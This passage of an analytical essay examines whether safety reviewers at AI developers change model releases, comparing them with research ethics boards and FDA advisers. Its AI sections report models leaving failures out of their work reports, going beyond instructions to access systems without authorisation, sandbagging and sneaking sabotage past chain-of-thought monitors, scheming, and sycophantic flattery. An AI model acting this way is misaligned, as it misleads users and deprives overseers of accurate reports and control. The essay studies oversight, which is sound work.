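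The political timing also matters. Beaumont reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and days after OpenAI had paused some training. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Launching a model with a known tendency to do the same would have been embarrassing, whatever the reviewers thought. The tests mattered because they revealed that tendency, but the same scores might not have stopped a launch at a less politically sensitive time.

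Reporters disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was "delaying" the release, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* both reported that OpenAI would not release the model. Zeff's version looks right so far, since he also reported that OpenAI would turn to the safety of future models, and the next Astra model it released was GPT-6.2.

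### What OpenAI fixed in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the more efficient GPT-6.2 Sol. In its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends Astra for users' hardest projects.

The system card's highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, don't list what had been wrong with GPT-6.1 and how OpenAI fixed it. They compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model OpenAI had released. The new models did about as well on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

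This is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. A model that fails at one step of a task and doesn't mention it misleads its user about what it did. OpenAI evidently treats this as a form of dishonesty, since the system card has a section called "Blocker Deception". So OpenAI shelved one model that reported its work less honestly than its predecessor, and seven weeks later released another with the same kind of decline. The second decline may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have fixed the other problem, overstepping instructions, and considered the remaining one tolerable by itself. Without GPT-6.1's scores, nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that it changed its standard.

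OpenAI made at least one fix before launching GPT-6.2. Tests had shown that the new models were easier to jailbreak, meaning that a carefully written prompt could get past their refusals, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem. He also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and more often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

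For users, the refusal of GPT-6.1 meant a fairly short delay, after which they got a newer model. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 in October, they would have had it for 17 to 47 days before the GPT-6.2 system card appeared. The decision still mattered, because a model that misreports its own actions could do a lot of damage in six weeks at ChatGPT's scale. But the commercial cost was lower than the word "scrapped" suggests, and a refusal that costs a company little is weaker evidence that reviewers could stop a release when more money is at stake.

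### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September with several changes that OpenAI attributes to safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", first because everything stopped after the Hugging Face breach, and then because the company took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI hasn't published the original launch date or said how many weeks each cause added. Only the second part of the delay could have come from people reviewing Astra itself, since the model wasn't involved in the breach.

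The evidence that Astra had reached the Critical threshold was strong. Staff tested it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While attacking them, Astra found and used two more, previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also used a single web page to break out of a browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer.

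On 7 August, before it had firm results, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in its Astra model. A company that only wanted to launch quickly could have argued about the threshold for longer. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity.

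Competition doesn't explain the decision well either. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted that its own protections were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. This case contradicts the simplest version of the ratification view, in which no company slows down while a rival keeps going. It is still consistent with a more careful version, in which boards approve what executives already want, because the Hugging Face breach had given OpenAI's executives their own reasons for caution.

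The safeguards changed what customers could do with the model:

- On a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Accounts that OpenAI considers riskier get a model that refuses more.
- If the misalignment monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. For programmers who reach the model through their own software, the task simply ends.
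- The small group that got the most advanced cybersecurity functions first included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, which OpenAI declined to name, Fortune reports.

OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. Its willingness to inconvenience paying customers suggests that it probably wanted to do more than look careful.

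The limit on cybersecurity functions also matters more than the staged launch of the whole model. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". A gap of a few days could be ordinary launch logistics, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described the cybersecurity restriction as part of OpenAI's response to the model's Critical designation.

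OpenAI launched Astra despite known problems with monitoring it. The company's monitors depend partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When staff pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.

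OpenAI said in its defence that these failures appeared mostly when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In one test, staff gave each model very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable. Transformer was more critical, describing a model with dangerous hacking skills that researchers "can't understand or confidently control".

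Somebody at OpenAI therefore accepted the residual risk knowing that one of the main new safeguards had become less dependable. A SAG recommendation on that kind of decision would be worth reading. OpenAI does say that its internal use of Astra shaped the safeguards.

### Anthropic's restrictions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's stated reason was therefore at least partly sound.

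On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given Anthropic about two months in which to prepare them, which looks like a sensible use of limited access. It's not clear that Anthropic had ever planned a general release of Mythos Preview, though, and without a plan there is nothing to compare the decision with. The company's current policy gives such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the same two people decided in April, a safety official took part, but that doesn't tell us whether they disagreed at any point. (The US government's order to withdraw two Anthropic models that June was a separate matter.)

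On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also announced a delay in training, and said that no incident had prompted it. The pause is unusual because it commits Anthropic in advance on a whole group of models, and it is hard to assess after five days. It has no end date, and Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters are good enough. If Anthropic had no new model ready for general release that winter, the pause may have little effect.

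### Two releases from 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Its policy at the time required them for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for previous models but couldn't for Opus 4, so it added the safeguards without having established that the model could give such help. They included filters that block dangerous questions and answers as they occur, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without them. This difference suggests that the threshold had a real effect.

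Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4, even inside Anthropic, because it schemed so often. Anthropic included this finding in its system card and replied that its own staff had seen similar behaviour and had since largely fixed it. Apollo's advice may have had little influence, however, since Anthropic was finding the same fault at roughly the same time and was unlikely to launch an unfinished version anyway.

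This case also provides some evidence for the ratification view. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders trying to steal the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the change as a weakening of the requirement just before it applied. Anthropic may have had good reasons, because protecting anything from a skilled employee is very difficult, but changing a rule so soon before a model has to meet it is what critics expect companies to do.

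OpenAI's open-weight model is a simpler case, and this time OpenAI named the SAG. The company postponed the model twice in the summer of 2025. Altman attributed the first delay to an unexpected research result. The second came in July, a week before the planned launch, and Analytics Insight reported that it was for more safety tests. Caution made particular sense because nobody can recall published weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had released a strong open-weight model on the day of the second delay, and some observers suspected that OpenAI simply wanted time to improve its own model. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late.

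The model card describes how staff retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate what an attacker might do with the weights. The SAG reviewed this work, concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold, and let the release go ahead. OpenAI didn't say whether the SAG had asked for the tests or only read the results. If it asked for them, it probably delayed the release by a few weeks and gave the company much better evidence; otherwise, it may have ratified the plan.

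### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite its own staff's doubts. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of its decision to launch the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, the company ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, checked for serious safety risks and tried the update on a small share of users. The automated tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, but some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured it.

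OpenAI then chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions, and afterwards called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was misleading because people tend to like flattery, so the evidence in favour of the launch was partly a product of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI had also started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy.

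OpenAI launched the update on schedule even though some of the people who reviewed it were uneasy. Executives didn't quite overrule a review body, because the testers gave impressions and OpenAI doesn't describe any of them as asking for a delay. The SAG may never have looked at the update, since the Preparedness Framework didn't cover sycophancy.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them well and users liked the model. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and offer an early trial to users who wanted to give feedback.

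Seventeen months later OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1, partly because of deception. OpenAI doesn't seem to have connected this decision to GPT-4o, and other things had changed by then, so it is not clear evidence that OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o or that the new rule worked.

The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 had test results showing that it was worse than its predecessor, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling. OpenAI had also spent the summer of 2026 dealing with agents that broke into other people's systems. Either difference could explain why the later objection succeeded.

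### The cases side by side

The table uses the earlier scale of outcomes: 1 refusal, 2 delay, 3 restricted access, 4 added safeguards, 5 better evidence, 6 no change.

| Release | Plan | Who raised the problem | Who decided | Outcome | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | General release | Some expert testers, informally | OpenAI, no names given | 6, then a rollback | How many testers had doubts, and who weighed them |
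| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | General release | Anthropic's staff; Apollo, about an early version | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under company policy | 4 | Whether Apollo's advice changed anything |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, August 2025 | Release in mid-July | Not stated | Altman announced the delay | 2 and 5 | Who asked for the extra tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown | Not stated | Presumably chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 3 | Whether Anthropic ever planned a general release |
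| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Release some weeks earlier | Internal testers, after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, no names given | 2, 3 and 4 | What the SAG recommended |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Launch in October | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI; Jain explained the decision | 1 | Test scores, and any role for the SAG or SSC |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unknown | Internal testers | OpenAI, no names given | 4 | How it compares with GPT-6.1 |
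| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Unknown | Not stated | Amodei announced the pause | 2 and 3 | Which models, and for how long |

Some of these codes are debatable. GPT-6.1 could count as a delay if GPT-6.2 is mostly the same model with repairs, which OpenAI hasn't made clear. Mythos Preview could count as a delay as well as a restriction, because the public got a similar model two months later. The codes describe what happened to each release, whatever the cause, so a 4 means only that the company added safeguards. The evidence on whether reviewers were responsible is discussed above.

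That evidence is strongest for GPT-6.1, where a known plan changed after researchers objected. It is weakest for the November pause and Mythos Preview, where neither the plan nor the objectors are known. In most of the other cases, a written threshold or a bad test result seems to have mattered, and it's hard to tell how much the reviewers influenced the decision.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

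Seven of the eight rows show some change, but the eight are not a fair sample. They are releases that made news or that a company chose to explain, so they underrepresent reviews that approved a sound plan.

Even a known refusal rate can't settle the question, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and in practice outsiders don't know the rate. Suppose a company makes 50 deployment decisions in a year, refusing 2 releases, changing 18 and approving 30 unchanged. If the press reports both refusals, 3 of the changes and 1 of the approvals, refusals make up a third of the cases the public hears about but only 4% of the decisions.

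A second company also makes 50 decisions and refuses 5, but it drops 4 of those models before anyone outside the company has heard of them. The public learns of 1 refusal, 3 changes and 2 approvals. This company refuses 10% of its plans, more than twice the first company's rate, yet refusals make up half as large a share of its publicly known decisions.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
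| Deployment decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals | 2 | 5 |
| Actual refusal rate | 4% | 10% |
| Cases the public hears about | 6 | 6 |
| Refusals among them | 2 | 1 |
| Apparent refusal rate | 33% | 17% |

The mix of outcomes among public cases matches the mix among all decisions only if the public is equally likely to hear about a decision whatever its outcome. For frontier models, that likelihood clearly varies by outcome, and nobody outside the companies knows how many decisions had each outcome.

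The public learned about GPT-6.1 because OpenAI dropped it shortly before a planned launch and a reporter found out. If OpenAI had abandoned it in the spring under a code name, the public might never have known. Even in September, without Zeff's report, the main sign could have been the skipped number between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and software companies skip version numbers for many reasons.

Small fixes are even easier to miss. The adjustment to GPT-6.2's refusals takes up one line in a list of highlights, and a fix that engineers made months earlier because they expected a review might not appear in any public document.

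Approvals despite doubts are also hidden, and this gap in the record favours the companies. The public knows that testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update because it failed so visibly that OpenAI had to explain itself. OpenAI hadn't described the update in detail beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. If testers had similar doubts about other updates that caused no scandal, those updates would look like routine launches.

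Companies also choose what to disclose. Announcing a safety delay can win praise from governments and researchers but worry investors, so it's not obvious whether OpenAI and Anthropic announce too many of their delays or too few. No Google DeepMind model appears in the table. The company's Launch Review forum may never have held a model back, or it may have done so repeatedly without a public announcement.

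The list of published models can't be used as the total number of decisions, because it leaves out models that companies dropped before naming them. It also omits many decisions that OpenAI's framework sends to review, such as the internal use of a much more capable agent. OpenAI should be able to use its records of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions to count how often the group asked for changes or more evidence, and how often executives agreed. Publishing those counts once a year would reveal very little about any particular model.

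## What high approval rates on research ethics boards show

Frontier developers don't publish counts of what their reviewers ask for, but it has been possible for half a century to count what research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards (IRBs), ask for. A board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it, and boards disapprove very few. Judged by refusals alone, nearly every ethics board would seem only to ratify what researchers want, but that measure leaves out the changes boards require.

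An IRB's power comes from the law. Research on human subjects generally can't begin until a board has approved it, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office. In 1972, the press revealed that a government study at Tuskegee had left African American men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin became the standard treatment. Two years later, Congress required institutions that wanted federal health research money to set up boards.

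So an IRB's review is binding, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. The two are more alike in how their members are appointed. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), which printed a national commission's report on IRBs, explains that the institution creates its own board and selects the members. A university that wanted grants therefore picked the people who could block its research, although federal rules required at least five members and didn't let it fill every seat with its own people.

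### How often boards ask for changes

The commission paid the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center to study how boards used this power. Bradford Gray, Robert Cooke and Arnold Tannenbaum drew a random sample of 61 institutions from more than 420 and asked about research their boards reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975. Interviewers spoke to more than 2,000 researchers, more than 800 board members and almost 1,000 subjects or people who had consented on a subject's behalf.

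According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards modified or requested more information about 50% of projects and approved 44% as submitted. (Data were missing for the other 6%.) They most often required changes to consent, in a quarter of proposals. They changed the scientific design, the choice of subjects, the risks or the protection of confidentiality in only 3 to 4% of proposals each. The average board spent almost an hour of meeting time on each proposal, which suggests that review was more than a formality.

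Boards also differed a great deal. Researchers reported changes to every proposal at 14% of boards, while no more than a third of researchers reported any changes at another 22%.

Bernard Barber and colleagues had found less intervention by boards in 1969. They interviewed one person at each of 300 institutions with a biomedical board, and 34% of the boards had never modified or rejected a project. The result isn't directly comparable with the later survey, because Barber counted boards and Gray counted projects. One person's memory is also weak evidence about a whole board, and a board that reviewed two harmless studies a year might never have had a reason to object. But any boards that only ratified researchers' plans were probably among that 34%.

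Later counts from other countries also show few refusals and many changes. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research* covers 25 committees. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* covers one Italian committee, and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* covers one in Kyrgyzstan. Rowan Chlebowski counted a year of decisions at an American teaching hospital for a 1984 article.

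| Board | Studies considered | Approved as submitted | Changed, queried or deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 US institutions, 1974–75 | Sample of projects | 44% | 50% | Not stated |
| One US teaching hospital | 168 | 28% | 72% | 0 |
| 25 French committees, 1994 | 1,143 | 31% of the 976 analysed | 69% of the 976 analysed | 1.4% |
| Israeli military, 2013–15 | 329 | 51% | 41% | 6% |
| One Italian committee, 2014–18 | 822 | 54% | 46% | 2.4% |
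| One Kyrgyz committee, 2018–22 | 138 | 55% | 45% | 0 |

The Italian refusals overlap with the other two columns, and the Israeli board exempted the remaining 2% of its proposals from review.

The refusal figures in the last column can miss large changes in a committee's decisions. The Italian committee refused no studies in 2014 or 2018, but the share it asked to revise rose from 21% (13 of 61) to 57% (119 of 207).

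A high approval rate can also mean that the proposals were fine. In a survey Robert Cleary published in 1987, the heads of American political science departments reported that boards had cleared 159 studies without change, cleared 22 after changes and refused none. Political scientists mostly ask people questions, so boards often have little to fix.

A board can also stop a study without formally refusing it. Chlebowski's board officially disapproved no studies, but it deferred 13, and researchers dropped 4 of those instead of resubmitting. In France, applicants withdrew 48 protocols before approval, three times as many as the committees rejected. Some applicants may have lost funding or interest, and others may have expected a rejection. A count of the SAG's refusals would also miss a case in which OpenAI's staff withdrew GPT-6.1 before the group gave an opinion.

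Since 2008, a team of specialists, technical writers and lawyers in the Israeli military has screened research proposals before they reach the ethics board, and has helped researchers meet the board's standards. From 2013 to 2015 the team received 377 proposals. It exempted 35, turned away 13 with flaws it considered unfixable, and passed 329 to the board, which rejected 19. The board's figures therefore leave out 13 of the 32 proposals that failed, as well as any changes the team suggested to the others.

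Reviewers can also slow a study down. Many American cancer centres must put trials through a scientific committee as well as an IRB. At the Simmons cancer centre in Texas, 226 trials went through full committee review between January 2009 and June 2013, and the median trial waited 55 days for approval. Approval took 35 days when the committee needed one decision and 116 when it needed three. Even trials with no requested changes or clarifications took 39 days, while those with four or more took 73. The requests may not have caused all of that difference, since complicated trials probably attract more questions and take longer anyway.

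### Substantive and cosmetic changes

The changes that research ethics boards require can be substantive or cosmetic. A substantive change affects what happens to the subjects (halving the dose of a drug, for example), who takes part, who watches for harm, or how well people understand the study when they agree to join. A cosmetic change, such as correcting a comma, affects only the paperwork.

Gray and colleagues compared versions of the same consent forms from before and after review to see whether review improved them. They scored the forms for readability and for how well they covered six topics in the federal rules, such as the study's purpose, its risks and the subject's freedom to withdraw. On average, the approved forms were no more readable or complete than the submitted ones, even when the board had insisted on changes. Boards were also no more likely to ask for changes to a bad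 form than to a good one.

The forms had plenty of room for improvement. Only 18% were complete or nearly so, at most 15% were as easy to read as *Time* magazine, and 30% didn't mention the risks. The two scores could have missed some corrections, such as replacing a false sentence with a true one of the same length. Even so, this is strong evidence that boards can demand many changes without achieving much.

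A more encouraging result was that the boards that most often changed consent forms also approved the most complete ones, and those forms were already more complete when researchers submitted them. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare notice attributes this indirectly to the boards' attention to consent, which would make it anticipatory influence. But boards that handled mostly biomedical research both asked for more changes to consent and approved more complete forms, so medical schools may have had stricter boards and more careful researchers.

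The Israeli board asked for 190 revisions to 134 proposals. Of the 54 about consent, 40 only required the researcher to add a standard sentence, for example that refusing to take part would not affect a soldier's service. In most studies that addition would be nearly cosmetic, but an eighteen-year-old conscript who is afraid of his commander might need to read it. Another 44 revisions dealt with research methods, and eight dealt with which soldiers could take part. In two of those eight, the board told researchers to recruit from the general military population instead of from basic trainees.

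Observers of board meetings have seen the same focus on consent. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews didn't compare risks and benefits, and 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk didn't address how to reduce that risk. Panel members may have considered these questions while reading the proposal and found nothing to discuss. That could reasonably explain some of the omissions, but probably not the missing comparisons in half of the reviews.

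Lidz and colleagues also found that panels often asked researchers to change a study's design. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that at a Thai university, more than 90% of clinical studies received comments on their methods and about half on their sample size. These comments can matter a lot, because a trial too small to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. But *Flying Blind* reports that members of American boards have consistently said in interviews that they don't evaluate scientific merit systematically, in some cases because they don't feel qualified.

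### Whether subjects are safer

Researchers have studied many aspects of ethics boards, but not whether they protect people. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, screened more than 4,000 titles and abstracts, kept 198 articles, and reported that the field had no agreed criteria for judging ethics review. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) goes further, arguing that published studies don't try to measure a board's effect on the welfare or rights of subjects. More data on staffing and review times would not measure that effect.

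APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* argues that counting the problems boards find is also a poor way to measure how well they protect people. A board that raises 200 trivial objections would score higher than one that prevents a death. The article suggests comparing how often research harms people from decade to decade. That is a better measure, but many other things change in a decade, and serious harm is so rare that there would be few cases to compare. In Gray's survey, researchers reported some harm to subjects in 3% of projects, most of it trivial or temporary, but nobody knows what the figure would have been without the boards.

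A federal advisory committee on radiation experiments had new reviewers examine 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. They rated each study from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). About two-thirds received a 1 or a 2, but 14% received a 4 or a 5, and every study in that group carried more than minimal risk. Some consent forms, for example, implied that an experimental drug might help patients when this was very unlikely. The committee chose mostly radiation studies, so 14% isn't an estimate for research in general. But the ratings suggest that the review system's mistakes were concentrated in the studies where they could do the most harm.

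### Boards that received a bad study on purpose

An investigator can test how alert a board is by submitting a deliberately inadequate proposal. Every such plan falls short (*f* = 1) and nobody repairs it before review (*a* = 0), so the refusal rate in the earlier formula equals *r*, the share of inadequate plans that the board stops.

In 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz tested ethics boards by sending the same three proposals to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges, 22 of which agreed to review them. Each proposal had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they didn't agree on what was wrong with them. The chair of one board complained afterwards that judging scientific design wasn't a board's job. If so, the test was partly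 unfair, but it's unclear who else was responsible for judging the design.

In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee how GAO investigators had tested ethics boards with a fictitious study. They invented a medical device company, a researcher with a counterfeit medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They took the technical details from the internet and kept parts of the study plan vague. The device matched several of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) examples of significant-risk products. The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, which are private boards outside the organisations whose research they review.

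One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". GAO had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. The board didn't check this claim, though a search of the FDA's online database would have shown it was false. The other two boards did much better. One asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, which had never taken place, and an employee later called the plan "junk". A member of the third board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

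Three boards are far too few to estimate how often commercial reviewers miss a bad study. GAO also picked them partly because they asked for less paperwork at the start, and it lied to them, which most researchers don't do. But the test exposed a problem that an average would hide, which is that a company needs only one approval. The fake company got one despite two refusals. If every board independently stops two-thirds of bad studies, the chance that three boards all stop the same study is (2/3)³, or about 30%. A company willing to try all three therefore has about a 70% chance of approval.

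GAO also set up a fake board and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery. Because the research was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could legally have approved it without registering with any federal agency.

### Boards that depend on fees

According to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, Coast IRB in Colorado approved the device. Coast said it had trusted its members' credentials and was reforming its reviews. It agreed to stop taking on new studies of FDA-regulated products and later closed.

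Independent boards reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO. They have an advantage over university-run boards because they have no stake in a university's grants or reputation. But they earn money by reviewing studies, and some policymakers worry that they will prioritize reviewing more studies over reviewing them carefully. A sponsor who finds one board too demanding can take the next trial to another board.

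In Gray's survey, researchers gave lower ratings to boards that often asked them for more information, which hints at how this pressure could work. In the 1970s such dissatisfaction probably did a board little harm, because most researchers had to use the one at their own institution. But a board that competes for customers could lose business if it gets a reputation for asking awkward questions.

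Mergers, partly funded by private equity, have reduced the number of independent boards. Senator Warren's office (2023) said that private equity had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. That is plausible, but mergers also leave sponsors fewer boards to choose from, which could make it easier for a board to be strict.

Recusal, the usual safeguard against conflicts of interest, doesn't help much when the conflict comes from fees. *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* describes how board members are supposed to declare a personal interest in a study and stay out of its review. At a commercial board, everyone works for an organisation that wants the sponsor's business, so recusing everyone with a conflict would leave nobody to do the review.

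It is harder to show that fees make reviewers lenient in practice. Two of the three commercial boards in GAO's test rejected the study. Other boards charge fees too. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* found that eight of twelve committees charged for reviews, at about $415 on average. The six committees with records of rejections for 2002 had turned down between 0% and 10% of studies, much like boards elsewhere.

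The US government does little to check whether the roughly 2,300 research ethics boards it oversees protect participants. The Office for Human Research Protections, which covers federally supported health research, aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At that combined rate, the average board could expect a visit about once every 17 years. Inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations, but neither agency has assessed whether boards' reviews protect participants, partly because there is no validated way to measure that. The Government Accountability Office recommended that the agencies look for one, and the health department agreed.

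### What carries over to frontier AI

Research ethics boards that refused almost nothing still asked for changes to roughly half of the proposals they saw, which makes rare refusals much weaker evidence that a board only ratifies decisions. But the record of ethics boards also undermines the claim that many requested changes prove a review is working. A developer could report that its reviewers had asked for changes to every model, even if those changes were only to the wording of the system card.

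The difference in legal force limits the comparison. The SAG might ask for changes as often as an IRB but get fewer of them, because its requests aren't binding. Google DeepMind's arrangement looks closer to an IRB because its written framework makes approval a condition of release, but unlike a university bound by federal law, the company could rewrite that rule.

Ethics boards also handle far more cases. The average board in Gray's survey reviewed 43 proposals a year, while a frontier developer might launch five major models. If reviewers at both refused 5% of plans, and each decision were independent, the ethics board would have about an 11% chance of a year without refusals (0.95⁴³), and the developer would have a 77% chance (0.95⁵). A year without refusals would therefore be a little surprising at the ethics board but would show almost nothing about the developer's reviewers. With only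 five launches a year, the developer's staff also have fewer chances to learn what reviewers object to, although written capability thresholds partly make up for this.

The SAG depends on executives but isn't paid per review, so it is more like a university's board than a commercial one. Commercial boards are a better comparison for outside assessors if they depend on developers for contracts or access to models. A developer could then favour quick and agreeable assessors, as GAO's fake company favoured boards with less paperwork. But it would have less need to, because outside assessors have no vote on a launch.

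The methods used to study ethics boards may be more useful for studying AI review boards than the approval rates are. OpenAI could let an outsider compare the release plans that staff send to the SAG with the plans that executives approve, as Gray's team compared consent forms. It could also give the SAG a fabricated Safeguards Report with a serious flaw and see whether anyone notices. That would be harder to arrange than GAO's test, because the SAG's members presumably know which models the company is building, whereas Coast had dealt with its customer only by email and fax.

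## What agreement between FDA advisers and the FDA shows

Unlike research ethics boards, the FDA's advisory committees can only advise, much like the SAG. They are panels of outside experts that vote on questions about drugs, vaccines and medical devices. They usually vote in public, so researchers can compare hundreds of votes with the decisions that followed. The FDA agrees with its advisers roughly four times in five, but this alone doesn't show that they influence it, because a committee that everyone ignored could match the FDA's decisions about as often.

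### From application to vote

When a company applies to sell a new drug in the US, FDA staff review the evidence and FDA officials decide. Consulting an advisory committee is optional, and the division reviewing the product usually decides whether to do so, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. The division can consult one at any stage, even after the product is on sale. If the FDA doesn't refer a new drug to a committee, it must explain why in writing, according to Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*.

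According to McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes*, FDA staff finish a first review and set the questions before they convene a committee. The members read briefing documents from the staff and the company, then meet, typically for a whole day, to hear presentations, question both sides and discuss the evidence. Since 2007, all members have voted at the same time and explained their votes afterwards. Before that, they voted aloud, one after another, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) describe in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*.

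About half of the voters are temporary members who join for a particular meeting because of their expertise. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, counted 658 temporary and 657 permanent members across 88 drug meetings, with a median of 15 people per meeting.

FDA advisory committees don't always vote on whether to approve a drug. Between 2001 and 2010, the FDA held 190 meetings about original applications. By McKinsey's count, committees voted on approval at 63 of them, voted only on other questions at 70, and didn't vote at 57.

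### Two counts of agreement

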